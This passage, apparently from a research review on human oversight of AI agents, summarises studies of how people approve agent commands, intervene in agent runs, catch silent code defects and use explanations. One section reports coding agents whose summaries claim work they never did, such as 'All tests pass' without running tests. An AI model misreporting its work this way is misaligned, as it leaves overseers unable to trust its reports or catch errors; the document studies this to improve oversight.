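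*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with more encouraging results, tested a browser extension that highlights the evidence for an agent's answer on the web page. Each of the 92 participants did some tasks with highlighting and some without. With highlighting, accuracy rose from 65% to 77%, and the average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. However, participants without highlighting had less information than those who used the original Magentic-UI display, which included the trace and screenshots, so there was more room to improve. The accuracy figures also combine tasks where the agent's answer was right with tasks where it was wrong. The third Magentic-UI study shows that such a total can rise without people catching more errors.

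Better displays can help people understand an agent's run. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about what an agent had done. With a new interface, they were 38% faster and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93% (p = 0.031). But these were proxy tasks, and participants did not have to decide whether to accept the agent's work.

### How agents' reports differ from what they did

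In ordinary use, the agent often writes the summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares such summaries with logs of what the agents did, from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Software records the logs automatically, so the agents can't embellish them.

On average, a report referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions, mostly because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, even a perfectly accurate report of that length would leave out 93% of the log. A good summary has to leave things out, so a report should be judged by whether it keeps what the reader needs for her decision.

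The false claims are more troubling, because a developer who believed them would have no reason to check. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run a test. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command. The amount a report left out also gave little warning of trouble. Reports from sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the log than reports from other sessions.

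The rate of false claims in these reports is unknown. A language model labelled 35.3% of the claims unsupported, but when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56% of them. Most of the disagreements were over claims that the model had accepted and they had not, so they draw no conclusions from the 35.3% figure.

They also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

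LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|.

LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report. Suppose an agent planned to read a file, edit it and run a test, but never ran the test. If it reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan but only two-thirds of it matches the log, so the result is 0.33. A positive number means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

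The typical result was zero, but results rose strongly as agents departed further from their plans. The formula itself produces part of this pattern. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the result can't be positive. The sessions that departed furthest from the plan are better evidence. Their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log, even though logs are usually much longer and so offer many more chances of a match.

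A reasonable-looking process is therefore even less reassuring. A reviewer who finds the steps in an agent's own account sensible may be approving a plan the agent did not carry out.

It also means that a score for summaries has to take accuracy into account. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave each report to a language model, which could work out about a fifth of the types of action in the log. But scoring reports this way can reward a false claim. The agent that reported passing tests had run commands, so a reader who believed its report would correctly infer the type of action but be wrong about the tests. All their sessions involved coding agents, and reports by web agents may differ.

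### Errors that agents correct themselves

A further difficulty for a person watching an agent work is that not every error calls for intervention. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 traces of agents that used websites and desktop software. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. Of the 1,403 errors, the agents corrected 725 without help.

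In one example, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. A supervisor who took over at the first wrong click would have correctly identified an error but might have gained nothing by stepping in.

The agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on a set of desktop and browser tasks and 32.8% on a set of web tasks. The median correction took two steps on the first set and three on the second, though some took dozens. A supervisor can still use the rule p × C > K if p is the probability that the error will persist and corrected errors do no harm. Suppose K, the burden of an intervention, is half of C, the harm from an uncorrected error. She should then step in at once on the web tasks, where 67% of errors persist, but not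 on the desktop and browser tasks, where 45% do. In practice she could often wait a few steps to see whether the agent corrects itself. Waiting would be a bad idea if the agent were about to send an email or make a payment, because it might recognise the mistake only after the harm was done.

Corrected errors also matter to someone reviewing a finished run. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study treated an early error as proof that everything after it was unreliable. In the traces with errors that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18.0% when they corrected only some, and 20.6% when they corrected none. An error the agent later fixed is therefore a much weaker reason to reject its work than one it left uncorrected.

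So a study of when people intervene needs more than a list of the agent's errors. It also has to establish what would have happened if the person had waited. Duan and colleagues built a method that predicts this from the task and the last few steps. The method identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on which model drove the agent, and about three in ten of its warnings concerned errors that the agent went on to correct. They did not carry out any interventions. An error that persists without help might also persist with help, so their data show where an intervention might be useful but not where it would work.

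### Measuring when people step in

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who did 20 web tasks each with an agent they could pause or override. They describe each person's interventions with four measures. Take a single task of ten steps, in which the person acts at steps 4, 5 and 9 and the agent does the rest:

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
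|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Separate interventions divided by all steps | 2 / 10 = 0.20 |
| Intensity | The person's steps divided by the agent's steps | 3 / 7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average point in the task at which the person acts | (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60 |
| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 2 / 2 = 1.00 |

These measures separated the participants into four groups. One group hardly ever intervened, and another intervened often, mostly late in the task. A third made brief corrections and returned control to the agent, while a fourth intervened rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. Participants intervened to correct errors, to add preferences they had not mentioned, and to get past parts of a website that the agent could not handle, so an intervention does not always mean that the agent made a mistake.

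The measures would help test explanations, because they could show whether a summary makes people step in earlier or hand back control more often. But they do not show whether stepping in was a good decision. Someone who interrupts sound work early and briefly could score the same as someone who prevents a serious mistake.

The same problem affects the models that Huq and colleagues trained to predict interventions. The models learnt from when people *did* step in, so they may fail to flag errors that people tend to miss. Predicting interventions is also hard. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as always predicting no intervention, although it did identify some interventions.

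People may also need different kinds of help to prevent an agent's bad actions than to stop them once they appear. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they were involved. Agents took problematic actions less often when the strategy centred on a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. Whether people intervened depended partly on their recognising that a risky moment called for their judgement.

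A test of oversight should measure how many problematic actions agents take separately from the share that people stop. Suppose agents take 30 problematic actions in 100 tasks and people stop 40% of them, so 18 get through. If reviewing the plan reduces the 30 to 20 and people still stop 40%, 12 get through. The work is safer, but people are no better at deciding when to intervene.

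## Two studies of approving a coding agent's work

A person supervising a coding agent allows or refuses its requests to run commands and change files, then accepts the finished code or sends it back. Two studies from 2026 measured how often people stop such an agent when they should, without any special explanation. Their results are a baseline that an explanation would have to improve on.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

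Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reports the larger study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers blocked the command (13.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%).

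The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. This *blinding* matters because people who know a study is about dangerous commands will look for them. In an online game about approving an agent's commands, players missed only about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. Those players were presumably looking for threats, though the game's commands also differed from those in the trial.

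Only the text of the request had changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. This substitution let the study test a decision about a dangerous action without risking harm. It also gave every tester exactly one decision with a known right answer, which is rare in ordinary use.

But the testers had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. Under the rule p × C > K, someone whom an error would barely harm should approve nearly everything. A developer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read each command. However, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, so the rate in everyday work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Some testers may also have read the command and failed to recognise the danger, and Anthropic does not break the results down by programming experience.

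Anthropic published the trial to support switching its product from human approval to an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in showing that people do badly, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, only a very large bias could reduce a good detection rate to 13.6%.

### The decline over a session

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The two groups should have been alike if the command's timing was random, but Anthropic does not say whether it was. Testers who reached their fiftieth request may have got that far partly because they clicked through requests quickly.

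Fatigue is also not the only way to explain a real decline. A tester who starts with no idea how often the agent's requests are dangerous, and then sees n safe ones in a row, might reasonably put the probability that the next is dangerous at

1 / (n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 14% chance of danger after five safe requests and 2% after 50. It is sensible to expect less danger after a long run of safe requests. But it is a mistake to stop reading them, because the text of a new request can reveal a danger that the earlier ones did not.

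An explanation might help if it made unusual requests easier to notice. A longer explanation attached to every request could hinder people by giving them more to read and perhaps tiring them sooner.

### Refusals that nobody counted

Every group in the trial saw the same description of the dangerous command, so the trial shows how badly people do with ordinary requests, but not whether better wording would help them.

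Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused safe requests, so nobody can calculate how well they told safe requests from dangerous ones. If they refused 3% of safe requests, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse single requests in practice, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, it would be zero, because they would have refused safe and dangerous requests equally often.

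The decline is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose refusals of safe requests fell from 4% early in the session to 0.7% after 50 requests. Then d′ would be about 0.8 throughout, which would mean the testers had become more willing to approve everything but no worse at recognising danger. Sending them fewer requests might then help more than wording the requests better.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, reports both kinds of mistake. In one group, 34 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day and approved or refused each of its 18 actions, which the screen described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond the user's request. On average, participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

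The plain language may not explain the result, because much else differed from Anthropic's trial. Participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, and the session was too short for anyone to answer 50 requests. The right answer was also more debatable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as a mistake because nobody had asked for the call. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

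Another of Yan's groups shows that wording is not the only influence on approval. These 35 people first set standing rules for kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing whether to allow them, forbid them or decide each time. They mostly chose to decide each time. They then approved 66.8% of requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that had set no rules, although both groups read identical descriptions. This is weaker evidence than a fully random comparison, because people's own rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control, so their ratings did not reflect the difference in approvals.

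### Plans and single requests

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its single requests, according to Anthropic. One reason may be that plans are easier to compare with what the user wants. A plan might propose replacing a login page while keeping the existing accounts, whereas a single request may show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 incident reports in the paper, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking.

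If people intervene more readily when they can see what an action is for, a better description of each command should help. The usage figures fit this idea but do not establish it, because a plan also gives people more to object to. Suppose users object to 3% of individual steps, whether they meet them in a plan or one at a time. If the objections are independent, the probability that a plan with 16 steps contains at least one objectionable step is

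1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%.

The whole difference could therefore arise even if people examined each step of a plan no more closely than they examine a single request.

People may also reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with error. They may simply prefer another approach, and changing direction takes little effort before the work has started. Users see a plan once but can receive dozens of requests, so fatigue could also produce a difference in how often they reject each. They may also see plans mainly for harder tasks, where there is more to disagree about.

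Neither rate shows whether the decisions were right. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of requests, more than the 97% that users approve now. So a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The trial is better evidence because it gave people the same kind of decision when the right answer was to refuse.

Even if people do judge plans better, agents sometimes depart from their plans, as the logs of coding sessions showed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. Someone who scrutinises the plan and then approves every request could miss the point at which the agent departs from it.

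A direct test would keep the commands the same and change only how the screen presents them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has a suitable design, with 80 volunteers divided equally among four approval screens. Each person approves or refuses 12 actions, some unsafe and some legitimate. Two of the screens contain the same facts, but one lists earlier events in order of time and the other links them to show their combined consequences, so a difference between those two groups would be due to the arrangement. A similar comparison within a trial like Anthropic's could show whether a description that improves short, attentive decisions still works after 50 requests, though it would need more testers to detect a smaller improvement.

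### Approval in everyday use

Approval rates also leave out commands that run without a request, so the 3% refusal rate covers only the requests people still saw. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with requests switched off entirely.

People who automatically approve everything an agent does may still be watching it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving each step with intervening occasionally. Whether they appear to supervise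 less or more than beginners therefore depends on whether a study measures approvals or interruptions.

The number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people caught, either. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product, because only enthusiasts are likely to have reached 750 sessions within a few months.

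*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. The trial's low detection rate gives some reason to doubt that people read requests as carefully as they say, although the trial involved different people and a careful reader can still misjudge a command.

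Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to review its actions much more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not significant. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%). Hearing about problems may not have made them careless, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the result suggests that general warnings are not enough.

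Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve several types of risky action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check. It may equally be that careful people are more likely to read such lists.

### Code that passes its checks

Someone reviewing finished code can test it before accepting it. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 participants each use a coding agent for three short Python tasks in each of two rounds. In each round, the agent produced correct code for one task, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks for another, and code that failed the checks for the third, with a comment pointing out the problem. The team varied the order of these conditions and the sets of tasks between participants. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

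Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants therefore had to deal with the visible failures to finish, and the study gives no detection rate for visible failures to compare with the 39% for silent ones.

A silent defect is easy to miss because some tests don't expose it. One billing program was supposed to subtract refunds from what each member owed, but the agent's version ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. Another program was meant to combine overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also combined classes that followed one another without a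 gap. Only one of 12 participants fixed that defect.

An explanation could point people to the right requirement only if somebody knew which one that was. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work may explain its code clearly but repeat the misunderstanding in the explanation.

Participants with more programming experience fixed more of the silent defects. Self-rated beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1% (p = 0.041). The exact percentages are unreliable because the groups were small. The six beginners fixed the defect in two of 12 tasks, and the seven advanced programmers did so in eight of 14. Experience of using AI agents had no detectable effect. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so the people most likely to miss a defect had no particular doubt to prompt them to ask for help.

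A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (p = 0.046). Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before one. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore treat the pattern as suggestive. If it is real, one success was enough to make people less alert, which would fit the decline in Anthropic's trial.

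### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how well people think they supervised the agent from what they did and what they achieved.

| Kind of oversight | Meaning | Measure | Result on silent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | The person's own view of how carefully and successfully she evaluated the work | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 | Confidence was high whether or not people fixed the defect |
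| Behavioural | Visible actions that seek or weigh evidence about the work | Reading code, running tests, questioning the agent and similar actions | People went beyond the required check in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Whether the person found and corrected the defect | Defect fixed or not | People fixed 28 of 71 defects |

Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had fixed the silent defect. In the first round it averaged 4.30 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not, and in the second round 4.22 and 3.94. Participants caught more defects in the second round, but their confidence did not become a significantly better guide. The web-agent summaries raise the same concern, because they made people surer of wrong answers.

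Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for the defects people fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Among the 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded (p = 0.014). But participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others. The rating is therefore better for comparing one person's tasks than for comparing groups who saw different explanations. Participants also gave the rating after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel they had been thorough.

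Visible activity can be equally misleading. Adjusted for task length, participants' typing and cursor movement were about the same whether the code had a silent defect or was correct. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses. Counting keystrokes to measure engagement could therefore rank a careful reader below someone who kept rerunning the same uninformative example.

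Time on the task was a better sign. People who missed the defect spent 5.8 minutes on average, about half as long as those who recognised it. Part of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it, so making everyone spend another five minutes would not necessarily help them catch many more.

An explanation could easily raise these substitute measures without improving the decision. If it led people to run three more tests, behavioural oversight would rise, but they would catch no more errors if none of those tests covered the faulty requirement. If it made the code sound sensible, perceived oversight would rise and people might check less. The surest test is to plant errors, as both studies did, and count how many errors people catch with and without the explanation.

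Such a test should also count how often people make correct work worse. Dissanayake and colleagues could have measured this because their study included correct programs, but they report no rate of harmful changes to those programs.

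## When an explanation's score predicts what people do

Planting errors and counting how many of them people catch is slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper measure that predicts the result. It might be a summary score (like the likelihood score in the driving study), people's ratings, or their results on a proxy task. Several experiments have compared such measures with what people then did, and their findings differ a good deal.

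### The same explanations in two tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of meals. The question was always whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four photographs of plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

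In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task. The researchers told them the true fat content and asked them to use the explanation to predict what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people decided about the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendation and explanations to help. Those 65, like everyone in the first experiment, saw one kind of explanation in each half of the session.

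| Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Trust, while predicting (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred, while predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Trust, while deciding (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred, while deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

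People caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates (p = 0.01), while the small difference when the AI was right was not significant. The proxy task did not reveal this advantage, because people predicted the AI equally well with both explanations. The ratings people gave while deciding favoured the less helpful explanation, but those from the proxy task favoured the similar plates, so a developer who relied on the proxy-task ratings would have chosen well. The experiments are therefore better evidence that ratings change with the task than that proxy tasks always favour the wrong explanation.

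If disagreeing with the AI counts as an intervention, people intervened on 63% of its wrong recommendations and 22% of its right ones when they saw similar plates, a d′ of about 1.1. With the ingredient lists, d′ was about 0.8. So the plates seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad, rather than only making them more suspicious. Even so, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time overall, while accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time.

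Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI from it, but they can decide about a meal by accepting the AI's recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making the real decision may have trusted the AI instead of checking the lists.

A small follow-up fits this idea. Eleven people made the real decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. But nobody measured effort or attention during the real decisions, and the reason may be simpler. Both explanations show what the AI identified on the plate, which a person needs to know to predict the AI, but to catch an error she also has to notice that the AI is wrong. When the AI mistook churros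 with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, people who saw the photographs could compare the two dishes side by side. Someone reading a list has to check words against a picture, which may be harder however much effort she makes.

### A score from a simulated listener

Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, found a score that predicted what people did. Fifty people looked at 24 dungeon maps and wrote 1,200 messages to help a partner find the treasure. The partner would see only the squares nearby. The researchers scored the messages by simulating the partner.

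A language model turns each message into a rough plan, which says what moves to favour and which parts of the map look promising. A simulated walker with the same limited view then tries to follow the plan. If the plan is unusable or keeps leading to dead ends, the walker goes back to the language model for a new interpretation of the message. After several attempts, the message's score is

U = −α × (average number of replans) − β × (length of the shortest successful path) + γ × (share of attempts that succeed).

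The weights α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Suppose they are 1, 0.1 and 10. A message that gets the walker to the treasure in 90% of attempts, with a shortest path of 20 steps and 0.5 replans on average, scores −0.5 − 2 + 9 = 6.5. With a vaguer message, the walker might get lucky once and match that shortest path, but reach the treasure only 40% of the time and need three replans. That message would score −3 − 2 + 4 = −1.

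The team picked a high-scoring, a middling and a low-scoring message for each map. Fifty new participants rated how helpful the messages were, and the ratings rose by 17.87 points with each step up in quality (95% interval 17.02 to 18.74). Another 150 people then searched for the treasure, with one message per map. Their paths were 3.65 moves shorter with each step up in quality (95% interval 3.00 to 4.25), or about seven moves shorter with a high-scoring message than with a low-scoring one. People who received a message, whatever its score, took 7.73 fewer moves on average than a separate group of 50 who received none.

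These messages guide a person's own route rather than describe an agent she might have to override, which makes the listener much easier to simulate. The walker has every reason to use the message, and if she misreads it, she soon finds out by reaching a wall. A supervisor can ignore an explanation entirely, and the best response to a persuasive one may be to reject the agent's work.

The ratings and the paths agreed here, unlike in the meal study. One reason may be that raters could check on the map where a message led. The messages also differed widely in quality, since the researchers chose them from different parts of the range. Finer distinctions were less reliable. Among the rated messages, 19 did well with the simulated walker but not with human raters, and 15 did the reverse. The messages that only people liked were twice as long and often gave exact numbers of steps, so one misunderstanding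 could send the simulated walker the wrong way. Zhou and colleagues do not report which of these two sets led real people to the treasure faster, a comparison that would have been a sharper test of the score.

### Showing people the score

Both of those studies used scores to compare explanations, but a developer could also show the score to the user. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with people who had to judge an AI's answer to a question about a picture they could not see, as a blind user might.

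They combined two scores. *Visual fidelity* is the share of details in the explanation that a second AI confirms by looking at the picture. *Contrastiveness* measures how well the explanation supports the chosen answer over the others:

P(explanation implies the chosen answer) / sum of the same probability over all the answers.

In one example, the AI wrongly answered that a photograph showed noon. Its explanation mentioned a clock but not the time on it. The probability was 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and close to zero for morning and dawn, so contrastiveness was 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. Only half of the explanation's details checked out, for a score of 0.5. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is a good reason to doubt the answer.

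Each version of the main test had 30 participants, who made 300 judgements, half of them about wrong answers. They could also say they were unsure. The counts below follow from the percentages that He and colleagues report:

| | Explanation only | With a random score | With the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 150) | 44 | 50 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 150) | 91 | 76 | 68 |
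| Right answers accepted (of 150) | 118 | 104 | 122 |
| Right answers rejected (of 150) | 21 | 27 | 13 |
| Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" | 59.1% | 59.9% | 70.2% |

The combined score helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Excluding unsure responses, d′ was about 0.6 with the explanation alone and 1.3 with the score. A random score cut acceptance of wrong answers from 91 to 76, about two-thirds of the real score's reduction, but it also reduced acceptance of right answers, and d′ stayed at about 0.6. In a study that measured only over-reliance, the random score would have appeared to provide most of the benefit.

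A follow-up was less encouraging. Participants judged each answer first alone, then with its explanation, and finally with a score as well. Adding the score improved accuracy much in only one of the four numerical versions, the one that showed both scores separately, where it rose from 54.8% to 64.2%. In the other three, accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less, although participants were unsure less often. The follow-up did not include the combined score that had worked best earlier.

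The team also found that people made better judgements when scores were closer to the true probability of a right answer. This closeness, or calibration, accounted for about 60% of the variation in how accurate people's judgements were. But the team compared only four kinds of score, and with so few, a correlation this strong would turn up by chance more than one time in five even if calibration and accuracy were unrelated.

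### How close the score is to the decision

These results make more sense if a score better predicts what people do when it includes more of the decision they face. The simulated walker had the same goal as a real one and could see no further. A trust rating includes neither the person's task nor what she knows. A general fidelity score may show that an explanation is accurate, but not that anyone can use it.

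The meal study fits this account reasonably well. Its proxy task involved real people, but it changed the question and told them the true fat content, which nobody knew when making the real decision. The account also has to include effort, because a simulated listener that always read the whole list would not reveal the problem that Buçinca and colleagues suspect. The experiment compared only two kinds of explanation, so it cannot separate these possibilities.

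The treasure hunt study is the best match, but it did not compare the walker-based score with a fidelity score. It compared that score only with two simpler ones, as predictors of ratings but not of path length. One was the number of words. The other came from a language model that chose each move directly from the message and the nearby squares, without making a plan. This model had the right task and view, but its score added almost nothing to the prediction. A listener model may need to match how people use an explanation, as well as what they want and know.

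The picture study supports only half of the account. Its scores bear on the user's question, which is whether the answer is right, but they don't involve simulating a user. They seem to help because the second AI has seen the picture, so they give people information they could not otherwise have had. The score closer to the decision was also not always the better one. When the screen called both scores "AI confidence", people were right 69.1% of the time with contrastiveness and 61.3% with visual fidelity. When it described the findings in words, they were right 61.3% of the time with contrastiveness and 68.6% with visual fidelity.

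A more direct test holds the task fixed and changes the listener. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to write short hints that help people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They first collected 21,263 decisions from people who had seen such hints, and built a simulator that predicts what a reader will decide. They then rewarded the model for hints that should lead readers to the right answer. Other versions of the model had different rewards, and 1,277 new participants tried the results:

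| What the training rewarded | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Right decisions by a simulated human reader | 63.8% |
| Right decisions by a reader simulated from a language model's choices | 55.2% |
| The model's own accuracy | 54.7% |
| People's preferences between hints | 54.0% |
| No hints | 50.2% |

The comparison between the first two rows is the best evidence for the account, because they differ only in whose decisions the researchers used to build the simulator. The language model was a poor substitute for people because it could already recognise AI writing. With the original hints, it was right 76.4% of the time, while people were right 51.3% of the time. A hint that is enough for the model may not help people. People chose the hints produced by training on preferences over the original hints 62.2% of the time, but their judgements were barely better than with the original model's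 hints (51.2%).

Even the successful simulator overestimated people's accuracy. It predicted that they would be right 71.2% of the time with the hints it had helped to train, but they were right 63.7% of the time before statistical adjustment. This can happen whenever a system searches for the explanation with the highest score, because the search also finds explanations whose scores are too high. The genetic search for driving clips has the same problem.

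The better hints may also have worked by revealing the answer, with readers simply following them. For texts written by AI, 81.4% of these hints pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with under 40% for every other version. With the original hints, people judging texts written by AI were right 65.3% of the time when the hint suggested an AI author, but only 37.3% of the time when it suggested a human one. They were therefore poor at recognising misleading hints, a skill that a supervisor needs. If people mostly follow the hints, it would be simpler to give them a verdict, since the version trained for its own accuracy was right 85.6% of the time without help.

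Older studies of image classifiers support the other part of the account, that general fidelity is a poor guide. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six ways of highlighting the parts of an image that a classifier used, with 1,150 participants. Scores for how faithfully the highlights reflected the classifier did not predict how well people learned to anticipate its decisions, and the relationship may have been slightly negative. Anticipating a classifier's decisions is still a proxy task, but *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021) also found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how accurately people and an AI classified images together.

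Replacing the fidelity score with a simulated listener carries a different risk, because the listener may predict behaviour without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of people to predict a classifier's outputs from explanations. On several datasets, the models agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They were mostly solving the problem themselves, and explanations made little difference. When the researchers hid the category names, the best explanation was one that only revealed them. Any score from a simulated listener should therefore be reported with the same listener's scores when it has no explanation and when it has an explanation that only reveals the answer.

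For take-overs from an agent, the account suggests scoring a set of clips e by the average, over many driving scenes x, of

P(x, e) × G(x).

P(x, e) is the probability that someone who has seen clips e would take over in scene x, and G(x) is what a take-over would gain, which is negative if the agent would have done well. Suppose half of the scenes are in the faulty left lane, where a take-over gains 1.5, and half are in other lanes, where it loses 1.5. Clips that make viewers take over 80% of the time in every lane score zero, while clips that make them take over in 80% of the left-lane scenes and 20% of the others score 0.45. The probabilities would have to come from a model of real people's take-over decisions, because a language model might be able to identify the dangerous scenes without the clips. None of these experiments tested such a score on an agent, so the idea that it would choose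 better clips than the likelihood score did is only a conjecture.

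## How much an explanation could have helped: two AI-advice experiments reanalysed

An explanation may have little effect because people already know most of what it could tell them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a method for calculating how much a decision could be improved and how much of that improvement an explanation provides. The paper applies the method to two published experiments in which people took an AI's advice about online reviews.

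### The best possible scores, with and without the case

Guo and colleagues first write down the decision problem. It consists of the possible states of the world, s, the actions a person can choose, a, a payoff u(a, s) for each pair, and the probability of each state. They also need to know what the person can see, x, and how often each x occurs with each state. For someone supervising a driving agent, the state is whether the agent is about to make a mistake, the actions are taking over and leaving it alone, and x is the traffic scene.

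Someone who had to choose without seeing the case could do no better than pick the action with the highest average payoff every time:

R₀ = max over a of E[u(a, s)],

where E stands for the average. An ideal reasoner sees each case, knows exactly how probable each state is given what she sees, and chooses the best action for that case. Her average score is

R_X = average over x of (max over a of E[u(a, s) | x]).

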